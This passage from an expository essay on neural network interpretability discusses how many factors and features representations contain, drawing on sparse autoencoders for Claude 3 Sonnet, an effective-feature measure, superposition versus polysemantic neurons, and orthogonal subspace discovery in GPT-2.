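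This is good evidence that the brain represents some factors on their own axes, but weaker evidence that there are few factors, because the comparison can reveal only factors the β-VAE had already found, and a face patch processes one kind of object.

Image generators also have a few directions with large effects. Moving a generator's input in one fixed direction can turn a head or age a face while changing little else. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used PCA to find such directions and reports that roughly the first 20 control large changes in layout and viewpoint, while later ones control appearance and detail. The directions need not lie along the generator's own coordinates, so they are evidence about how many factors are important, not about whether factors align with coordinates. This evidence is limited because a generator can produce convincing pictures while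 leaving out rare content.

### Millions of features in a language model

The evidence for many factors comes mostly from language models. The three sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million features that were active at least once in a large sample of text.

The larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That frequency is roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. If the pattern continues, finding a feature for a concept that appears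 once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Jack Lindsey, at the same company, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

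The frequency pattern may reflect the autoencoders more than Claude. An autoencoder can hardly learn a feature that almost never appears in its training data, and this data closely resembled Claude's. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two datasets explains the pattern. Still, the number of concepts they could find kept increasing as the dictionary grew, with no sign of a limit.

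These features were also not aligned with neurons. Among a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary, 82% had a correlation of at most 0.3 with every neuron in the earlier layers. This fits superposition, but a plain rotation would also produce it.

### Measuring how much a layer carries

Simply counting features gives a feature that appears once the same weight as one that is always active. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a weighted count instead. They run a sparse autoencoder, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and define the number of effective features as

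F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 is supposed to mean that features must share dimensions.

On 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. Bereska and colleagues then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one early layer, 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. Both numbers are more than ten times the layer's width.

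Networks trained to reverse short sequences used about 12 effective features, and those trained to sort them used about 10. When Bereska and colleagues gave the layer fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and the features did not become superposed. This is probably because superposition depends on sparsity, and these tasks need nearly all their features on every input. So whether a network has more features than dimensions depends on its task as well as its width.

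### Why a feature count is not a factor count

The first difficulty is feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, for example, became two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. Some features in the larger dictionaries represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. But the total number of features doesn't show how many of them represent new concepts rather than finer divisions of old ones.

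Bereska and colleagues tested this on a small network with a known task. As the dictionary grew, the effective count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. They therefore recommend using their measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

Duplicates also raise the count, as when an autoencoder uses one feature for a factor's positive values and another for its negative ones.

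Factors that need several dimensions cause a subtler error. If two neurons represent only hue, as a circle, and an autoencoder splits that circle into 36 equally active features, F is 36 and the measure gives 18 effective features per neuron, even though the single factor has all the dimensions it needs. Bereska and colleagues note that circular features break their assumptions, and other researchers have found circles for days of the week and months in language models.

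The count can also be too low. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a model could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. A model may therefore represent something even if it has no feature dedicated to it.

This last point also weakens the argument that a model must have many features because it knows about many things. Twenty independent yes-or-no attributes have just over a million combinations, enough to give each of a million people a different code. The best reply is that Templeton and colleagues found individual directions for people such as Abraham Lincoln and Rosalind Franklin, and that activating a feature often changes the model's output in the expected way. Setting a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the model uses the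 direction, but not that the bridge is an elementary factor.

### Do mixed neurons need superposition?

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that respond to unrelated things. In GPT-2, an older language model, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half the variance of only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise.

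The features may be fewer than the neurons but not aligned with them. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Its neurons then respond to x + y and x − y, as in the ball's rotated code. Training may also reach a good but untidy solution. According to the essay, this is one of the most likely alternatives to superposition, but useful mixtures like x + y probably do not explain neurons in language models that respond to clearly unrelated topics.

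Features may also not be directions. In one image network, scaling up a layer's activity changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen", even though the activity's direction stayed the same. However, linear readouts and steering work well enough to suggest that networks store most of their information linearly. The third possibility is that a network memorises its data in a dense binary code with no meaningful features. Theorists have constructed such networks, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce their extreme weights.

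The essay does not demonstrate these alternatives in a real model, and its author thinks superposition probably causes much of the mixing. Bereska and colleagues provide some evidence that mixing and superposition should be treated separately. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, is known to make neurons more mixed because features have to be stored redundantly, but in their experiments it reduced the number of effective features by up to half.

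The range of specific, usable directions in Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore better evidence than mixed neurons that a model can have more features than dimensions, even if millions of those directions turn out to be duplicates or fragments.

### Few at a time, many in total

The estimates for images and for language models measure different things, so both could be roughly right. In the earlier example of six directions in a plane, if only one factor is active at a time, every code lies on one of six lines. The data then have one dimension around almost any point, even though there are six factors.

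Intrinsic dimension counts the continuous factors that can vary around a typical example. It leaves out factors that are absent from that example and factors that are only on or off. Suppose a set of pictures shows a ball that can move in two directions, and a lamp is on in 1 picture out of 100. The pictures with the lamp on form a second two-dimensional surface, so the intrinsic dimension is still two. A dictionary of features, by contrast, is meant to include every feature that ever appears. In dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 12 million live features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

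Photographs of people probably have both kinds of factor. Pose, lighting and distance from the camera vary in every picture and affect many pixels. Other factors, such as whether the picture shows a particular person or someone holding a trombone, matter in very few pictures. A β-VAE trained on faces is well suited to finding the factors that vary in every picture, and a large sparse autoencoder is well suited to finding the rare ones.

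One layer could also hold both a few factors that always vary and many that are rarely active. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and must store 12 factors that always vary, plus n = 100,000 rare ones, of which k = 10 are active at a time. Giving each of the 12 its own dimension leaves 500 for the rare factors. The compressed-sensing estimate for those, k ln(n/k), is only about 92 dimensions before any constant multiplier.

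### Features that exclude one another

This division into dense and rare factors leaves out how the rare ones are related. Some are mutually exclusive, while others can occur together. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, but the sentence can be about any topic. Huang and Hahn (2025) argue in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that mutual exclusion may matter more for superposition than sparsity does.

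A toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used learned to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20. In each example, each group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise, so both groups were active together in 56% of examples. The network packed each group into its own five-dimensional subspace. Features overlapped within a group but were orthogonal across groups.

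To look for such subspaces in a real network, Huang and Hahn learn a rotation of the layer and divide the rotated coordinates into blocks. If a block contains one group of mutually exclusive features, the data within it lie along a few lines and each point has close neighbours. If a block mixes parts of several groups, the data are more spread out. They therefore train the rotation to bring nearest neighbours within each block as close together as possible, and merge blocks that remain strongly dependent. This roughly minimises the total correlation between blocks, whereas FactorVAE penalises the total correlation between single coordinates.

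They tested the method on GPT-2 Small in five cases where earlier research had identified which intermediate results the model uses, such as the identity of the previous word. They replaced the contents of one block at a time and scored how concentrated the effect was in a single block, from 0 (evenly spread) to nearly 1 (fully concentrated). The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks made by grouping autoencoder features and 0.21 for random blocks. In one layer, separate blocks held the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the general topic.

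These results support the existence of separate subspaces in GPT-2, but they do not show that the subspaces are naturally orthogonal, because the method allows only orthogonal blocks. The method also started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it could find at most 24 blocks in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and would have missed small variables or merged them with others. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller blocks.

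Part of the disagreement about the number of factors also comes from how they are counted. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so we can describe the current token as one factor with about 50,000 possible values or as about 50,000 mutually exclusive features. Disentanglement benchmarks count a variable like this as one factor, as Cars3D does with the identity of the car, while research on superposition generally counts each value as a separate feature.
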